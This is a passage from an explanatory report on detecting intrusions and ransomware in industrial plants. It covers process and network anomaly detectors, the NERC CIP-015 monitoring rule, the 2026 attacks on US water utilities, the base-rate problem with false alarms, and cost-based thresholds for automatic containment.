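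An owner can respond by recalibrating, which means keeping the model and choosing a new threshold from recent normal data. This works if the readings have merely shifted. With a threshold set on 2017 data, the 2015 model kept its false alarms low in 2019, but it no longer detected attacks well. Training a new model on the 2017 data had much the same result. Koistinen and colleagues suspect that the plant itself had changed between the recordings, so that the relations between its parts were different. (The two 2019 recordings last four hours each and contain only a handful of attacks, so they are weak evidence about detection.)

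These results show that the false alarm rate is a poor guide to whether a detector still works. Alarms can stay rare after a recalibration even though the detector has stopped catching attacks. The owner can only find out by periodically testing it with harmless simulated attacks.

If the dairy retrains its model every month, a valve that fails slowly will always look normal, and so will an intruder's changes to settings if they are gradual enough. Someone who knows the plant has to check each new training period for faults and tampering before the model learns from it.

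### What a process detector would show during ransomware

If ransomware encrypted SWaT's SCADA server, the PLCs would keep the water moving as before, so even a perfect process detector would find no anomaly in the readings. Kampourakis and colleagues acknowledge that their work cannot capture an attack that leaves the physical variables unchanged.

The SWaT dataset consists of snapshots from the SCADA system, and a detector that relied on the same source would stop receiving readings if the SCADA server went down. Wolsing notes that a detector can instead collect process values from the traffic between the controllers. A detector that did this on a separate machine would continue to work.

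The detector could then give operators who had lost their screens a second source of readings and some evidence that the process was still behaving normally. That might give them time to make an orderly decision instead of stopping the plant immediately. It would not reveal an intruder who was in the control network but had not yet done anything, which was the possibility that worried Colonial's managers. If the operators shut the plant down, the detector would probably raise a string of alarms, because the readings would be very different from the seven days of normal operation it was trained on.

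This method is better suited to detecting attackers who manipulate the process. At the smaller Polish heat and power plant, a process detector would presumably have raised an alarm when the attackers stopped the PLCs. But the staff already knew something was wrong, and an alarm that reports only abnormal readings could not have shown whether the cause was an attack or a contractor's error. A process detector is more useful when the damage is gradual or when someone has forged the readings on the operators' screens.

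### Ransomware aimed at controllers

Researchers have studied whether criminals could hold the controllers themselves to ransom. Encrypting files would achieve little, since a PLC has few of them and staff can reload its program from a backup. Dead Man's PLC, a 2023 research project, instead explored an attack that alters the controllers so that they monitor one another. If the owner tries to remove or restore one, or doesn't pay in time, the others switch the equipment into a harmful state.

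This would undermine the usual way to recover, which is to reset the PLCs and reload their programs, as staff at the Polish plant did within a short time. With a dead man's switch, resetting the first controller could set off all the rest, so good backups would no longer be enough.

Such research is the best argument for extending detection to the controllers and the physical process, but its support for process detectors is weaker than it first appears. The plant runs normally until the attacker carries out the threat, and by the time the readings show an anomaly, the damage may have begun. A change in the controller's program is an earlier sign. Wolsing describes a detector that times each cycle of a PLC's program and raises an alarm when the timing changes, which could expose altered code before anyone issues a demand.

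The process detector would still help against an extortionist who damages a few batches to prove the threat is real, or who quietly degrades production and asks for money to stop. These cases remain hypothetical for ransomware groups, which have easier ways to stop a plant. An owner with a limited budget should probably protect the hypervisor first, unless a hostile state is interested in the plant.

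None of the SWaT results would justify letting a process detector stop equipment without human approval. At one false alarm every three hours, the detector would shut the plant down eight or nine times a day. For the most urgent cases, the dairy's boiler already has a safety instrumented system, which works without a model of normal behaviour. A learned detector is more useful for deviations that stay within the safety limits, when an operator usually has a few minutes to check the tank.

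## Network monitoring: the US grid rule and the water utilities

A process detector can't detect an intruder until they disturb the equipment. A network monitor can detect them earlier, while they are still exploring the plant, because exploring it requires sending messages between its computers. The US grid regulator has approved a rule requiring this kind of monitoring at the most important grid sites from 2028. US water utilities have no equivalent rule, and in July 2026 attackers tampered with controllers at utilities in at least seven states.

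### From copied traffic to an alert

A network switch passes messages between the machines plugged into it. Many switches can also copy those messages to a spare port, called a mirror port or SPAN port, where the monitor plugs in. If a switch has no mirror port, an engineer can insert a tap, a small device that copies the signal, into the cable. In both setups the monitor only receives, so the plant keeps running if the monitor crashes. However, fitting a tap means briefly unplugging a cable, and a busy mirror port can drop some of the copies.

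Next, the monitor decodes the messages. In Modbus, one of the oldest and simplest industrial protocols, each kind of command has a number. Command 3 reads values from a controller's memory, and command 6 changes a single value. A monitor that decodes Modbus can therefore turn a stream of bytes into a record such as "operator screen to pasteuriser PLC, change target temperature, 72".

The monitor then collects these records for a learning period, often a few weeks, and builds its baseline from them. At the dairy, part of the baseline might look like this:

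| From | To | Command | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator screen | Pasteuriser PLC | Read temperatures | Every second |
| Operator screen | Pasteuriser PLC | Change target temperature | A few times a day |
| Historian | Pasteuriser PLC | Read all values | Every ten seconds |
| Engineering workstation | Pasteuriser PLC | Load a new program | Never during learning |

After that, the monitor raises an alert when a new pair of machines starts communicating, when a known pair uses a new command, or when the volume or timing changes a lot. The simplest baseline is a list of pairs and commands, and it can work well because people generate little of the traffic. A screen that reads the temperature once a second sends 86,400 nearly identical requests a day, and the set of machines changes only when somebody installs or removes one.

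### What NIST detected in the laboratory

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) demonstrated the method on real industrial equipment in two laboratory systems in 2020 (McCarthy, Powell and colleagues, *Securing Manufacturing Industrial Control Systems*). One had two robot arms loading and unloading simulated machine tools. The other used a real PLC to run a simulated chemical reactor with 41 sensors and 12 actuators. The researchers installed four commercial products, one at a time. Two monitored only the network, through three mirror ports in each system. A third added software on the computers, and the fourth checked the values arriving in a historian.

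Once the network products had a baseline, the researchers staged anomalies. These are some of them, with a judgement on whether a monitor needs a learned baseline to catch each one:

| What the researchers did | What stood out | Baseline needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Connected an engineering laptop that had been off the network during learning | An unknown device | Yes |
| Shared files between the operator screen's server and the engineering workstation | A new kind of traffic between the two | Yes |
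| Blocked the Modbus port on a machining station | A device that stopped answering | Yes |
| Sent the PLC a connection request from a public internet address | An outside address | No |
| Sent the PLC Modbus command 49 | A command that Modbus doesn't define | No |
| Made the operator screen request memory outside the PLC's valid range | An invalid address | No, if an engineer supplies the range |
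| Replaced the firmware on the PLC's network module | A rare, powerful command | No, but someone must check whether it was authorised |

The products detected anomalies in all 16 classes the project examined. This is good evidence that the method works on ordinary industrial equipment, but weak evidence about how well it works. The researchers chose the anomalies and knew when each would happen. The findings give no false alarm rate, and McCarthy and colleagues decline to compare the products because each had a different set of tests.

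The file-sharing test is the one that most closely resembles a ransomware attack. An intruder who encrypts files over the network, as in the WantToCry attacks, has to open file shares on one machine after another, which is very unusual traffic in a control network. Ransomware already copied to a server can encrypt that server's disks without sending any network traffic, so the monitor's best chance of detecting the attack is earlier, during the intruder's logins, scans and copying.

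### What spoils a baseline

McCarthy and colleagues write that the network baseline "is assumed to be normal at the time that it is captured". Their laptop test shows why this assumption matters. The researchers unplugged the laptop before the products began learning, so the products raised an alert when it was reconnected. If the laptop had stayed connected, the products would have learned it as part of the network, just as they would have learned an intruder's laptop.

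Maintenance causes the opposite problem, because legitimate work can be too rare to appear in the baseline. Suppose engineers load a new program onto the dairy's PLC twice a year on average, at random times. The chance that a learning period of *T* years includes no such visit is

P(no visit) = e^(−2*T*).

For 30 days this comes to 85%, so the engineers' next visit will very probably trigger an alert. To have a 95% chance of including at least one visit, the dairy would have to let the monitor learn for 18 months. That would give an intruder far more time to get into the baseline too. It is usually better to keep the learning period short and have someone who knows the plant review the result and add the rare but legitimate jobs by hand. (The plant also drifts away from any baseline over time, as SWaT did.)

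An attacker can also imitate each job added by hand. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported in November 2026 on CyberAv3ngers, an Iran-linked group that targets water utilities. According to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), the group ran legitimate engineering software on more than 65 rented servers, so its traffic resembles an engineer's normal session. A baseline of commands would be little help against this, but a baseline of which machines communicate with each other should still catch it, because a US waterworks has no reason to accept commands from a rented server in Switzerland. This protection fails if the attackers first take over the engineer's own computer.

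Older industrial protocols send everything unencrypted, while some newer ones can encrypt it. When they do, a network monitor can still record each message's sender, receiver, time and size, but it can't easily distinguish reading a temperature from changing one. Encryption is still worth using because it stops an intruder on the network from forging messages. Owners may need to collect records from the devices themselves to get the missing detail.

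The monitor also misses traffic that doesn't pass through a switch it copies. In NIST's chemical system, the PLC exchanged sensor values with the simulated reactor over a separate link, DeviceNet, so the mirror ports on the network switches didn't copy that exchange. If someone had forged a reading on that link, the PLC would presumably have passed on the false value in a normal message. Two virtual machines on the same hypervisor can also exchange data without using a physical switch. A controller at a remote pumping station, connected through its own cellular modem, may never send anything through the main plant's switches, and this gap mattered a great deal for water utilities.

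### What the grid rule requires

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the bulk electric system, mainly high-voltage lines, large power stations and the centres that control them. The standards become compulsory in the US when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In June 2025, FERC issued Order No. 907, *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1*, which approved a standard on monitoring inside control networks.

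Earlier standards concentrated on the electronic security perimeter, the boundary around a control network. CIP-015 addresses intruders who have already crossed it. The standard covers all "high impact" systems, whether or not they have an outside network connection, and "medium impact" systems that have one, according to *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A system's impact level reflects how much its failure would harm the grid. Low-impact sites are exempt, so the standard would normally not apply to a US wind farm like the ones attacked in Poland.

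According to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*, the monitoring duties start about three years after FERC's order, in 2028, and many utilities get two more years.

A covered utility has to do three main things:

- collect network data, from points that it chooses and justifies according to risk
- use at least one method to detect anomalous activity in that data
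- evaluate what it detects and decide what to do about it

The utility must also keep the relevant data and protect it from deletion or alteration, which should help investigators after an attack. CIP-015 doesn't require machine learning, and a list of permitted connections that an engineer wrote by hand could satisfy the requirement to detect anomalous activity. The rule also doesn't require automatic blocking or limit false alarms or missed attacks.

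Leaving the detection method open seems right. Several of NIST's anomalies needed only a fixed rule to detect, and a regulator that demanded a particular kind of model in 2025 might have to rewrite the standard every few years. The lack of a limit on errors is a bigger weakness, because a utility could comply with a monitor that raises more alerts than its staff can properly investigate.

In Order 907, FERC also told NERC to extend the standard to two kinds of system outside the perimeter: those that control or monitor electronic access, such as firewalls and login gateways, and those that control doors. FERC found that leaving them out would leave a security gap, according to NERC's *Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision*. An intruder who controls the login gateway can enter the control network as an authorised user, so the gateway is an obvious place to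 look for intruders.

In comments published by NERC (2025), one respondent objected that these systems often share a network with many devices that have nothing to do with the grid. The respondent said that monitoring all of them would add noise and distract staff from real security events. The objection is reasonable, because traffic near a login gateway is much less regular than traffic around a controller, so a baseline of it will be less reliable. But intruders tend to reach the part of the network around the controllers last.

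NERC's board adopted the extended version, CIP-015-2, on 17 June 2026 and sent it to FERC on 1 July, according to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator. FERC has since approved it, according to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*. Dragos says the drafting team also added virtualisation platforms and shared storage, which FERC hadn't asked for. That addition may matter most for ransomware, since attackers have stopped production by encrypting a hypervisor. A network monitor could flag a login to the hypervisor from a computer that has never managed it, though it can't detect the encryption inside the machine.

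### The July attacks on water utilities

On Monday 27 July 2026, utilities in several US states began to lose contact with controllers. The main public account is an alert issued three days later, FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers connected over the internet to two older models of Rockwell PLC, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, and changed their network addresses and passwords. Operators could no longer monitor the equipment and, in some cases, could not control it. Some utilities reported flooding, and some reported a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

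CISA issued its own warning the same day, saying that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and forced some utilities to operate manually for sustained periods, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*.

Minnesota had the largest publicly known cluster, with over 30 targeted systems, according to McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (2026). In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, an operator found the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. Residents drew on a tank while workers took manual control of the pump, and water was flowing again within a couple of hours, NPR reported. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that officials in Plymouth found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, disconnected the devices from the cellular network and ran everything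 by hand.

These towns recovered quickly because their equipment is simple and their tanks hold a reserve. A Minnesota plant that restarted within 90 minutes also had a usable backup, according to ASIS International. Colonial had fuel in its pipes too, but it could not run 5,500 miles of pipeline by hand at short notice.

As far as the public evidence shows, none of these incidents involved ransomware. Locking an operator out of a controller with a new password is a plausible first step in extortion, but the FBI and EPA alert describes no encryption and no demand for money. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems* (Jones, 2026) reports that investigators suspected Iran-linked groups. The FBI and EPA named nobody, and it isn't certain that one group was behind all the incidents.

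A network monitor would have given the operators little new information during the attack, because their screens had already lost the readings. When an attacker changes a controller's address, the controller disappears from the network, which is the same anomaly NIST produced by blocking a port. An alert about the first connection from an unfamiliar internet address would have been more useful, but only if the monitor covered that connection, and many of these controllers were on cellular modems at unstaffed sites. Even with that alert, the operators would have had little time to respond, because the attacker needed only moments to change a password.

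In their alert, the FBI and EPA mostly recommend measures that need no detector. They advise utilities to take controllers off the public internet, use strong passwords, and turn the key switch on the controller to "run", which blocks changes to its program. They also warn staff to check the program before turning the key, because turning it first could lock in an attacker's version, a risk similar to the problem with baselines. At least one organisation had already found altered programs at several sites.

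Small utilities can be slow to adopt even cheap measures. Alpena Township in Michigan, with about 9,100 residents, lost remote monitoring in the July attacks, although its water and sewer service continued. DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026) reports that the township's supplier offered to replace 15 old cellular modems with ones that support firewalls, for $14,495. In late August, the trustees postponed the decision until September. A township that postpones a purchase this small is unlikely to pay for a network monitor and for someone to read its alerts. Jones reports growing support for both stricter oversight of water utilities and more money for them. Without the money, a rule like CIP-015 would probably achieve little for the smallest utilities.

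### Ransomware at two water plants

Criminals also attacked water plants with ransomware in 2026, and those incidents went differently.

| Incident | Ransomware? | Method | Effect on operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several states, July | No sign of it | Changed addresses and passwords on exposed controllers | Manual operation, boil-water notices, some flooding |
| Minot, North Dakota, March | Yes | Ransomware that left the SCADA system inoperable | Manual operation |
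| East Coast plant, November | Yes | Encryption spreading from plant computers to a local government | No known effect on the water |

The 14 March attack at Minot fits the usual industrial pattern. Data Privacy + Security Insider reports that staff at the treatment plant had to switch to manual processes after the supervisory system failed.

The November attack spread from a water plant's network to that of the local government that oversees the plant. ThreatDown, a security company that was protecting the local government, describes the attack in *Ransomware hit a US water plant, then spread to the local government* (2026). The ransomware, a new strain called Booba, started on a machine on the plant's side of the network that didn't have ThreatDown's software. The first alerts came when it reached the government's side. ThreatDown's analysts isolated 48 machines at once, three of which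 were already encrypted.

ThreatRoundup's *Booba Ransomware Jumped From a Water Plant to Town Hall* (2026) reports that a different company managed the plant's side, which ThreatDown's analysts learned only when they phoned the customer. The plant's provider then took every computer there offline. Nobody has published how the intruder got in, how long they had been there, or whether any of the plant's computers ran the treatment process.

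ThreatDown presents the case as proof of its software's value, which seems fair for the 45 machines it saved. The case also shows what a network monitor could add. Neither company had software on both sides, but a sensor on the link between the two halves could have recorded a plant computer opening files on government machines. Somebody would have had to be responsible for that sensor, though, and the local government could have bought two good detection services without making anyone responsible for the link.

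### Coverage, and the five-day figure

Most plants have less monitoring than either of the November networks might suggest. In the 2025 SANS Institute survey, 12.6% of respondents reported full visibility, while Dragos estimates that fewer than 10% of OT networks have any monitoring. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because SANS surveyed security professionals about their own organisations, which are probably better protected than most, and Dragos's estimate covers networks worldwide, including those of companies that employ no security professionals.

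Without records, a company may never find out what happened during an intrusion. Help Net Security describes an attack on a US utility in May 2025, in which the attackers stole login details from a mobile device management system and reused them inside the network. Responders couldn't confirm whether the attackers had moved towards the OT because nobody had collected data from the neighbouring networks.

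Dragos's averages of 5 days for organisations with good visibility and 42 days across the industry may not measure the same thing. Its chief executive, Lee (2026), writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that the well-monitored organisations "detected and contained" ransomware in five days on average. But trade press coverage of Dragos's annual report gives 42 days as the average dwell time, which ends when someone notices the intruder or the intruder strikes. If both descriptions are accurate, only the five-day average includes the time between detection and containment.

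Dwell time is also an awkward measure of a defender's skill, because the average can be low simply because intruders act quickly. An intruder who encrypts everything on the third day has a dwell time of three days, while one whom a good monitor catches on the tenth day has a dwell time of ten.

Here too, one very long incident can distort an average. If nine companies deal with an intruder in 5 days each and a tenth takes 375, the average is 42 days, although nine of the ten did as well as Dragos's monitored group. Something similar may have happened, because respondents to the SANS survey said they contained 60% of incidents within 48 hours, though that survey covered all kinds of incident and ransomware may take longer. The median and the number of companies in each group would be more informative, but Lee's article gives neither.

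The industry-wide figure presumably includes the well-monitored companies, but this makes little difference. If they were a tenth of the total, the others would average 46 days.

The more serious problem is that companies choose whether to install monitoring, and those that do probably have other advantages, such as more security staff, that shorten incidents. Monitoring also changes which incidents get counted. A company with monitoring may record an intruder it removed on the second day, while a company without it misses a similar intruder that left on its own. The second company's records then contain only the long or destructive incidents, which raises its average incident length even if monitoring did nothing to speed up the response.

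The SANS survey also found that regulated sites reported about as many incidents as others but roughly 50% fewer financial losses and safety impacts. Rules like CIP-015 may not explain the difference, because regulated sites tend to be larger and better funded, and CIP-015 itself had not yet taken effect.

Monitoring very likely shortens some intrusions. Logs from Polish substations recorded the attackers' scans four days before the damage, and someone who had read them could have acted. The 37-day gap in Dragos's figures, however, is a poor estimate of how much time a particular plant would gain. A company with many similar sites could get a better estimate by installing monitors at a randomly chosen half of them and timing how long staff at each site take to find a harmless test intrusion.

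## A worked plant: how often a detector may be wrong

NIST's tests gave no false alarm rate, and the published rates for CanCal and SWaT come from conditions unlike those in a working factory. An owner can still calculate what rate a plant could tolerate. This example uses invented figures for an invented plant, a larger version of the dairy with 400 computers. A learned detector scores each computer once a minute, which makes 400 × 1,440 = 576,000 decisions a day, or about 2.1 billion in ten years.

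### Why most alerts are false

Even if the detector wrongly flags only 1 harmless minute in 100,000, the plant would get about 5.8 false alarms a day, or 2,100 a year.

Suppose also that ransomware strikes the plant once in ten years. Signs of the attack are present for 20 of the one-minute decisions, and the detector catches 95% of these. Twenty is generous, since a typical LockBit sample took less than six minutes to encrypt all of Davis's test files. Over ten years, staff receive 19 real alerts and about 21,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alert in 1,000 is real. If attacks came every year, the share would still be below 1 in 100.

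A detector that is right about 99.999% of harmless activity can still be wrong about most of its alerts if attacks are rare enough. Ignoring that rarity is a common mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the test also flags 1% of the far more numerous healthy people.

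If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

P(attack, given an alert) = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

In the invented plant, the base rate *b* is 20 in 2.1 billion, or about 1 in 100 million. Over ten years, raising the detection rate *d* from 95% to 100% would add one real alert, while halving the false-positive rate *f* would remove more than 10,000 false ones.

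Axelsson applied the formula to an imaginary office network that produced a million log records a day and suffered two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of alarms there would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion. In the plant, where attacks are about 2,000 times rarer, the same rate would make less than 0.1% of alarms real. A false positive rate is therefore low or high only in relation to a base rate. CISA advises owners to compare the two, but researchers don't always do so. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) states that the field still has no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate is.

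Real alert logs can also consist almost entirely of false or irrelevant alerts. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at NCSA, a US supercomputing centre. Only about 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. Another 49% were benign triggers, where the alert correctly matched its rule but the activity had a legitimate reason, and at least 27% came from failed attacks. NCSA's percentages don't transfer directly to a dairy, because its network is open to researchers around the world and attracts far more attempts.

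### One spurious containment in ten years

If the owner will accept one spurious containment in ten years, the detector may be wrong once in 2.1 billion decisions, or about 5 in 10 billion.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 576 a day | 1 in 110,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.8 a day | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 21 a year | 1 in 12 |
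| 5 in 10 billion | 1 in ten years | 19 in 20 |

If CanCal's events were comparable to one-minute decisions, its published rate of about 4 in a million would be some 8,000 times too high for the last row. No single plant could run a trial long enough to prove the rate that row requires.

The table uses a detection rate of 95% of attack minutes at every threshold, but a detector with a higher threshold would miss more of them. It could still catch a long attack. If it caught only 10% of attack minutes, and each minute were an independent chance, it would have an 88% chance of raising at least one alert in 20 minutes. However, that alert would take about seven minutes on average, and by then a typical LockBit sample would have finished encrypting.

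The owner can also base the alert threshold on how many false alarms staff can investigate. If they can properly investigate two a day, the detector may flag 2 in 576,000 harmless minutes, or about 3.5 in a million. The owner can then set the threshold using recent normal data, as Koistinen and colleagues did for SWaT. The action threshold needs a different calculation, because a mistaken containment does more harm than wasting staff time.

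### Grouping alerts and combining signals

Analysts can group alerts by machine and time and treat each group as one case. When an attacker took over a database server at NCSA in November 2021 and used it to attack other machines, the monitoring tool raised 1,100 alerts about that server, 1,069 of them of the same kind. Grouped this way, they make one case. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that detection rules without simple limits on repeated alerts cause significantly more work for analysts.

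Grouping alone doesn't make a case more likely to be real, though. In the invented plant, it would turn the 19 real alerts into one case but leave about 21,000 false alarms if those were scattered. The improvement comes from using the information in each group.

*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of ranking alerts on eight datasets, seven of them from testbeds. The best single method counted how many different kinds of alert a machine produced within about an hour. This works because a harmless fault tends to repeat one kind of alert, whereas an attack has several steps that can trigger different kinds. A weighted combination of all five methods scored 0.92 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Ranking by each alert's severity label scored 0.72. In a dataset with 44 real alerts among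 9,186, an analyst who read only the top tenth of the combined ranking would have seen 43 of the 44, compared with about 29 under the severity ranking.

The combined method uses alerts from before and after the one it is ranking, so the final rank arrives about half an hour late. With only earlier alerts, its average fell to 0.75. Uetz and colleagues call this drop manageable for security teams that need instant results. That may be true for a queue that people read, but half an hour is too late for automatic containment, and 0.75 is barely better than the severity labels.

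A system can also require two different detectors to agree. Suppose an endpoint detector and a network monitor each have a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and the system acts only when both flag the same computer in the same minute. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong once in 10 billion decisions, or about once in 48 years, which easily meets the owner's target.

Unfortunately, harmless activity often triggers both. The dairy's nightly backup may write thousands of compressed files and send them across the network, which can look like encryption to one detector and theft to the other. In general,

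P(both wrong) = P(endpoint wrong) × P(network wrong, given endpoint wrong).

If 1% of the endpoint detector's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the network monitor, both will raise a false alarm together about 21 times a year. That is 100 times less often than one detector alone would, but 1,000 times more often than if their errors were independent. To limit joint false alarms to one every ten years, no more than 1 in 21,000 of the endpoint detector's false alarms could share a cause with the network monitor's.

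Repeated alerts from a single detector share a cause even more often. If false alarms occurred at random, three on the same computer within 20 minutes would happen about once in 28,000 years. A backup job that confuses the detector could produce three in its first three minutes.

Signals work better in combination when they have different harmless explanations. A changed decoy file and a login to the hypervisor from an unfamiliar computer would be a good pair, because backup software reads decoys without changing them, and a technician who logs in from a new laptop has no reason to touch the decoys. But a system that requires both signals misses any attack that only one detector can pick up. At NCSA, the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues examined.

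Roelofs and colleagues (2024) combined weak signals at a company with more than 50,000 employees and detected all 592 attacks with 2 false positives. The invented plant has one attack in ten years, which is too few to check such a result on its own data.

### Control-room alarms and security alerts

Process engineers have long had standards for how many alarms an operator can handle. The main ones are ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and the guide EEMUA 191, now in its fourth edition as *Alarm Systems* (2024). According to IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), they set a long-term target of about one alarm per ten minutes at each operator's console. About two is sub-optimal, and more than two is poor. The reasoning is that an operator needs roughly ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover.

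Comparing the detector's 5.8 alarms a day with the allowance of one per ten minutes, or 144 a day, is misleading. The detector would use only 4% of the allowance, but in these standards an alarm signals a problem that requires the operator to do something. The person watching the dairy's steam valve usually can't do anything useful about a suspicious burst of renamed files.

Many operators also have no alarm allowance to spare. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* cites a study of 37 consoles that averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* describes an extreme case at an Esso site, where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift. The standards' targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write them, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering.

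The detector's alerts should therefore normally go to security analysts, whom these standards don't cover. IEC 62682 covers alarms that reach the operator through the control system (IEC, 2022). Analysts can use the control room's figure as a reminder that attention is limited, but not as a quota, because an investigation that involves phoning a plant and reading a day of logs takes much longer than ten minutes.

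Analysts also get used to false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes alert fatigue as a state in which too many alerts go uninvestigated, too many are false, or analysts' accuracy falls during a shift. Overloaded analysts skim by severity or suppress whole categories of alert. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 practitioners, in which 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false positives and 2 disagreed. The researchers recruited this small sample through senior managers.

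One example in the survey is the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target. A new detection tool flagged the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's staff had also switched off the tool's automatic deletion of malware.

How many false alarms people can tolerate is much less clear. In 2000, Axelsson found no experiments with security staff and used evidence from power stations, paper mills and similar plants instead. That evidence suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. *Cry Wolf* (2020) still found few quantitative experiments on analysts' performance. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) relies on simulation and leaves a planned study with 40 participants to future work.

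This gap matters financially. Suppose an investigation costs $100 and stopping the attack would save $5 million. Investigating 21,000 false alarms over ten years would cost $2.1 million. The detector can therefore be worth having even though nearly all its alerts are false, but only if the analyst has at least a 42% chance of recognising the real attack. Relying on that is risky when the analyst has already seen thousands of false alarms in a row.

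### When to act without asking

The owner can derive the action threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is under way, *B* the loss that prompt containment would prevent, and *C* the cost of a spurious containment. If the system acts, it gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. Acting is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

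Rearranging this gives the action threshold:

*p** = *C* / (*B* + *C*).

With *B* at $5 million, the threshold depends heavily on what the system would cut off.

| Equipment cut off | Cost of a spurious act (*C*) | Action threshold (*p**) | Spurious acts per attack stopped, at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | $0.2 million | 4% | 25 |
| Operator screen | $5 million | 50% | 1 |
| Process controller | $20 million | 80% | 0.25 |

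The laptop figure is deliberately high because it assumes the laptop holds the day's delivery orders. Even so, the system should isolate the laptop on evidence that would be far too weak to justify isolating the operator screen. A single 50% threshold for the whole plant would leave the laptop connected at a 40% chance of attack and cut off the controller at 60%.

The last column is *B*/*C*, the number of mistakes that would cancel out the benefit of stopping one attack. If the plant faces one attack every ten years, one spurious isolation of an operator screen every ten years would cancel out the benefit, as would one spurious isolation of a controller every 40 years. These rates are upper limits, and the system would have to make fewer mistakes to be worth its price.

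The probability must refer to a whole attack, not a single alert. Suppose isolating an ordinary laptop by mistake costs $1,000, which gives a threshold of 0.02%. About 0.09% of the detector's alerts are real, so under the rule it seems right to isolate a laptop at every alert. That would cost $21 million over ten years to prevent a loss of $5 million. This reasoning counts the benefit 19 times, once for each real alert, although there is only one attack to stop. If the false alarms are scattered, only 1 case in 21,000 is real, or 0.005%, which is below the threshold, so the rule correctly leads to leaving the laptops alone.

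Some current practice fits the rule fairly well. Since 2020, NCSA's security team has let software handle some network alerts without human involvement, for example by blocking an outside address. A mistaken block probably does little harm. By contrast, Alahmadi and colleagues report that most security teams avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business.

### What the rule leaves out

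The rule requires a true probability, but many detectors produce a score that only resembles one. Suppose a supplier trains a classifier on equal numbers of attack minutes and harmless minutes, and it gives a new minute a score of 95%. In the training data, that means odds of 19 to 1 in favour of an attack. In the plant, only about 1 minute in 100 million is an attack minute, so the same evidence raises the probability to only about 1 in 5.5 million. An owner who compared the 95% with the controller's threshold of 80% would shut down the controller even though an attack was very unlikely.

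A detector can also rank alerts well but give poor probabilities. In one of Uetz and colleagues' datasets, the combined method ranked alerts fairly well, scoring 0.84. But when they weighted each kind of alert equally, the method's scores were further from the truth than if it had given every alert 0.5. A plant attacked once in ten years has too few attacks to check whether alerts scored at 80% are real 80% of the time. A supplier could pool results from thousands of customers, but a rate averaged over offices may be wrong for a dairy.

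Injuries are harder to include in *B* and *C*, because somebody has to put a price on them, and the people at risk rarely choose that price. The owner could instead forbid the system from isolating any machine whose loss might injure someone, however high *p* is, which amounts to raising the threshold to 100%. Such a ban suits ordinary ransomware, which seldom touches controllers, but it is less clearly right for an attack like the one in Poland, where leaving the attackers connected to a controller could also be dangerous.

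Finally, the rule compares acting now with never acting, but the system could also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies of this kind as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Suppose someone in the control room can find out for certain within a minute whether an attack is real. If waiting that minute would lose an amount *L* in a real attack, acting at once is better only when

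*p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*).

This is the earlier formula with *L* in place of *B*. In one minute, a typical LockBit sample encrypted about 17% of Davis's test files. If the loss is proportional to the share of files encrypted, *L* is about $0.85 million, and the thresholds rise to 19% for the laptop, 85% for the operator screen and 96% for the controller. A quick and reliable check by a person is therefore worth most for the equipment that is most expensive to cut off by mistake. If nobody can check until the morning, the plant could lose nearly the whole $5 million in the meantime, and the thresholds return to about 4%, 50% and 80%.

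## Microsoft and Darktrace: containment without waiting for a person

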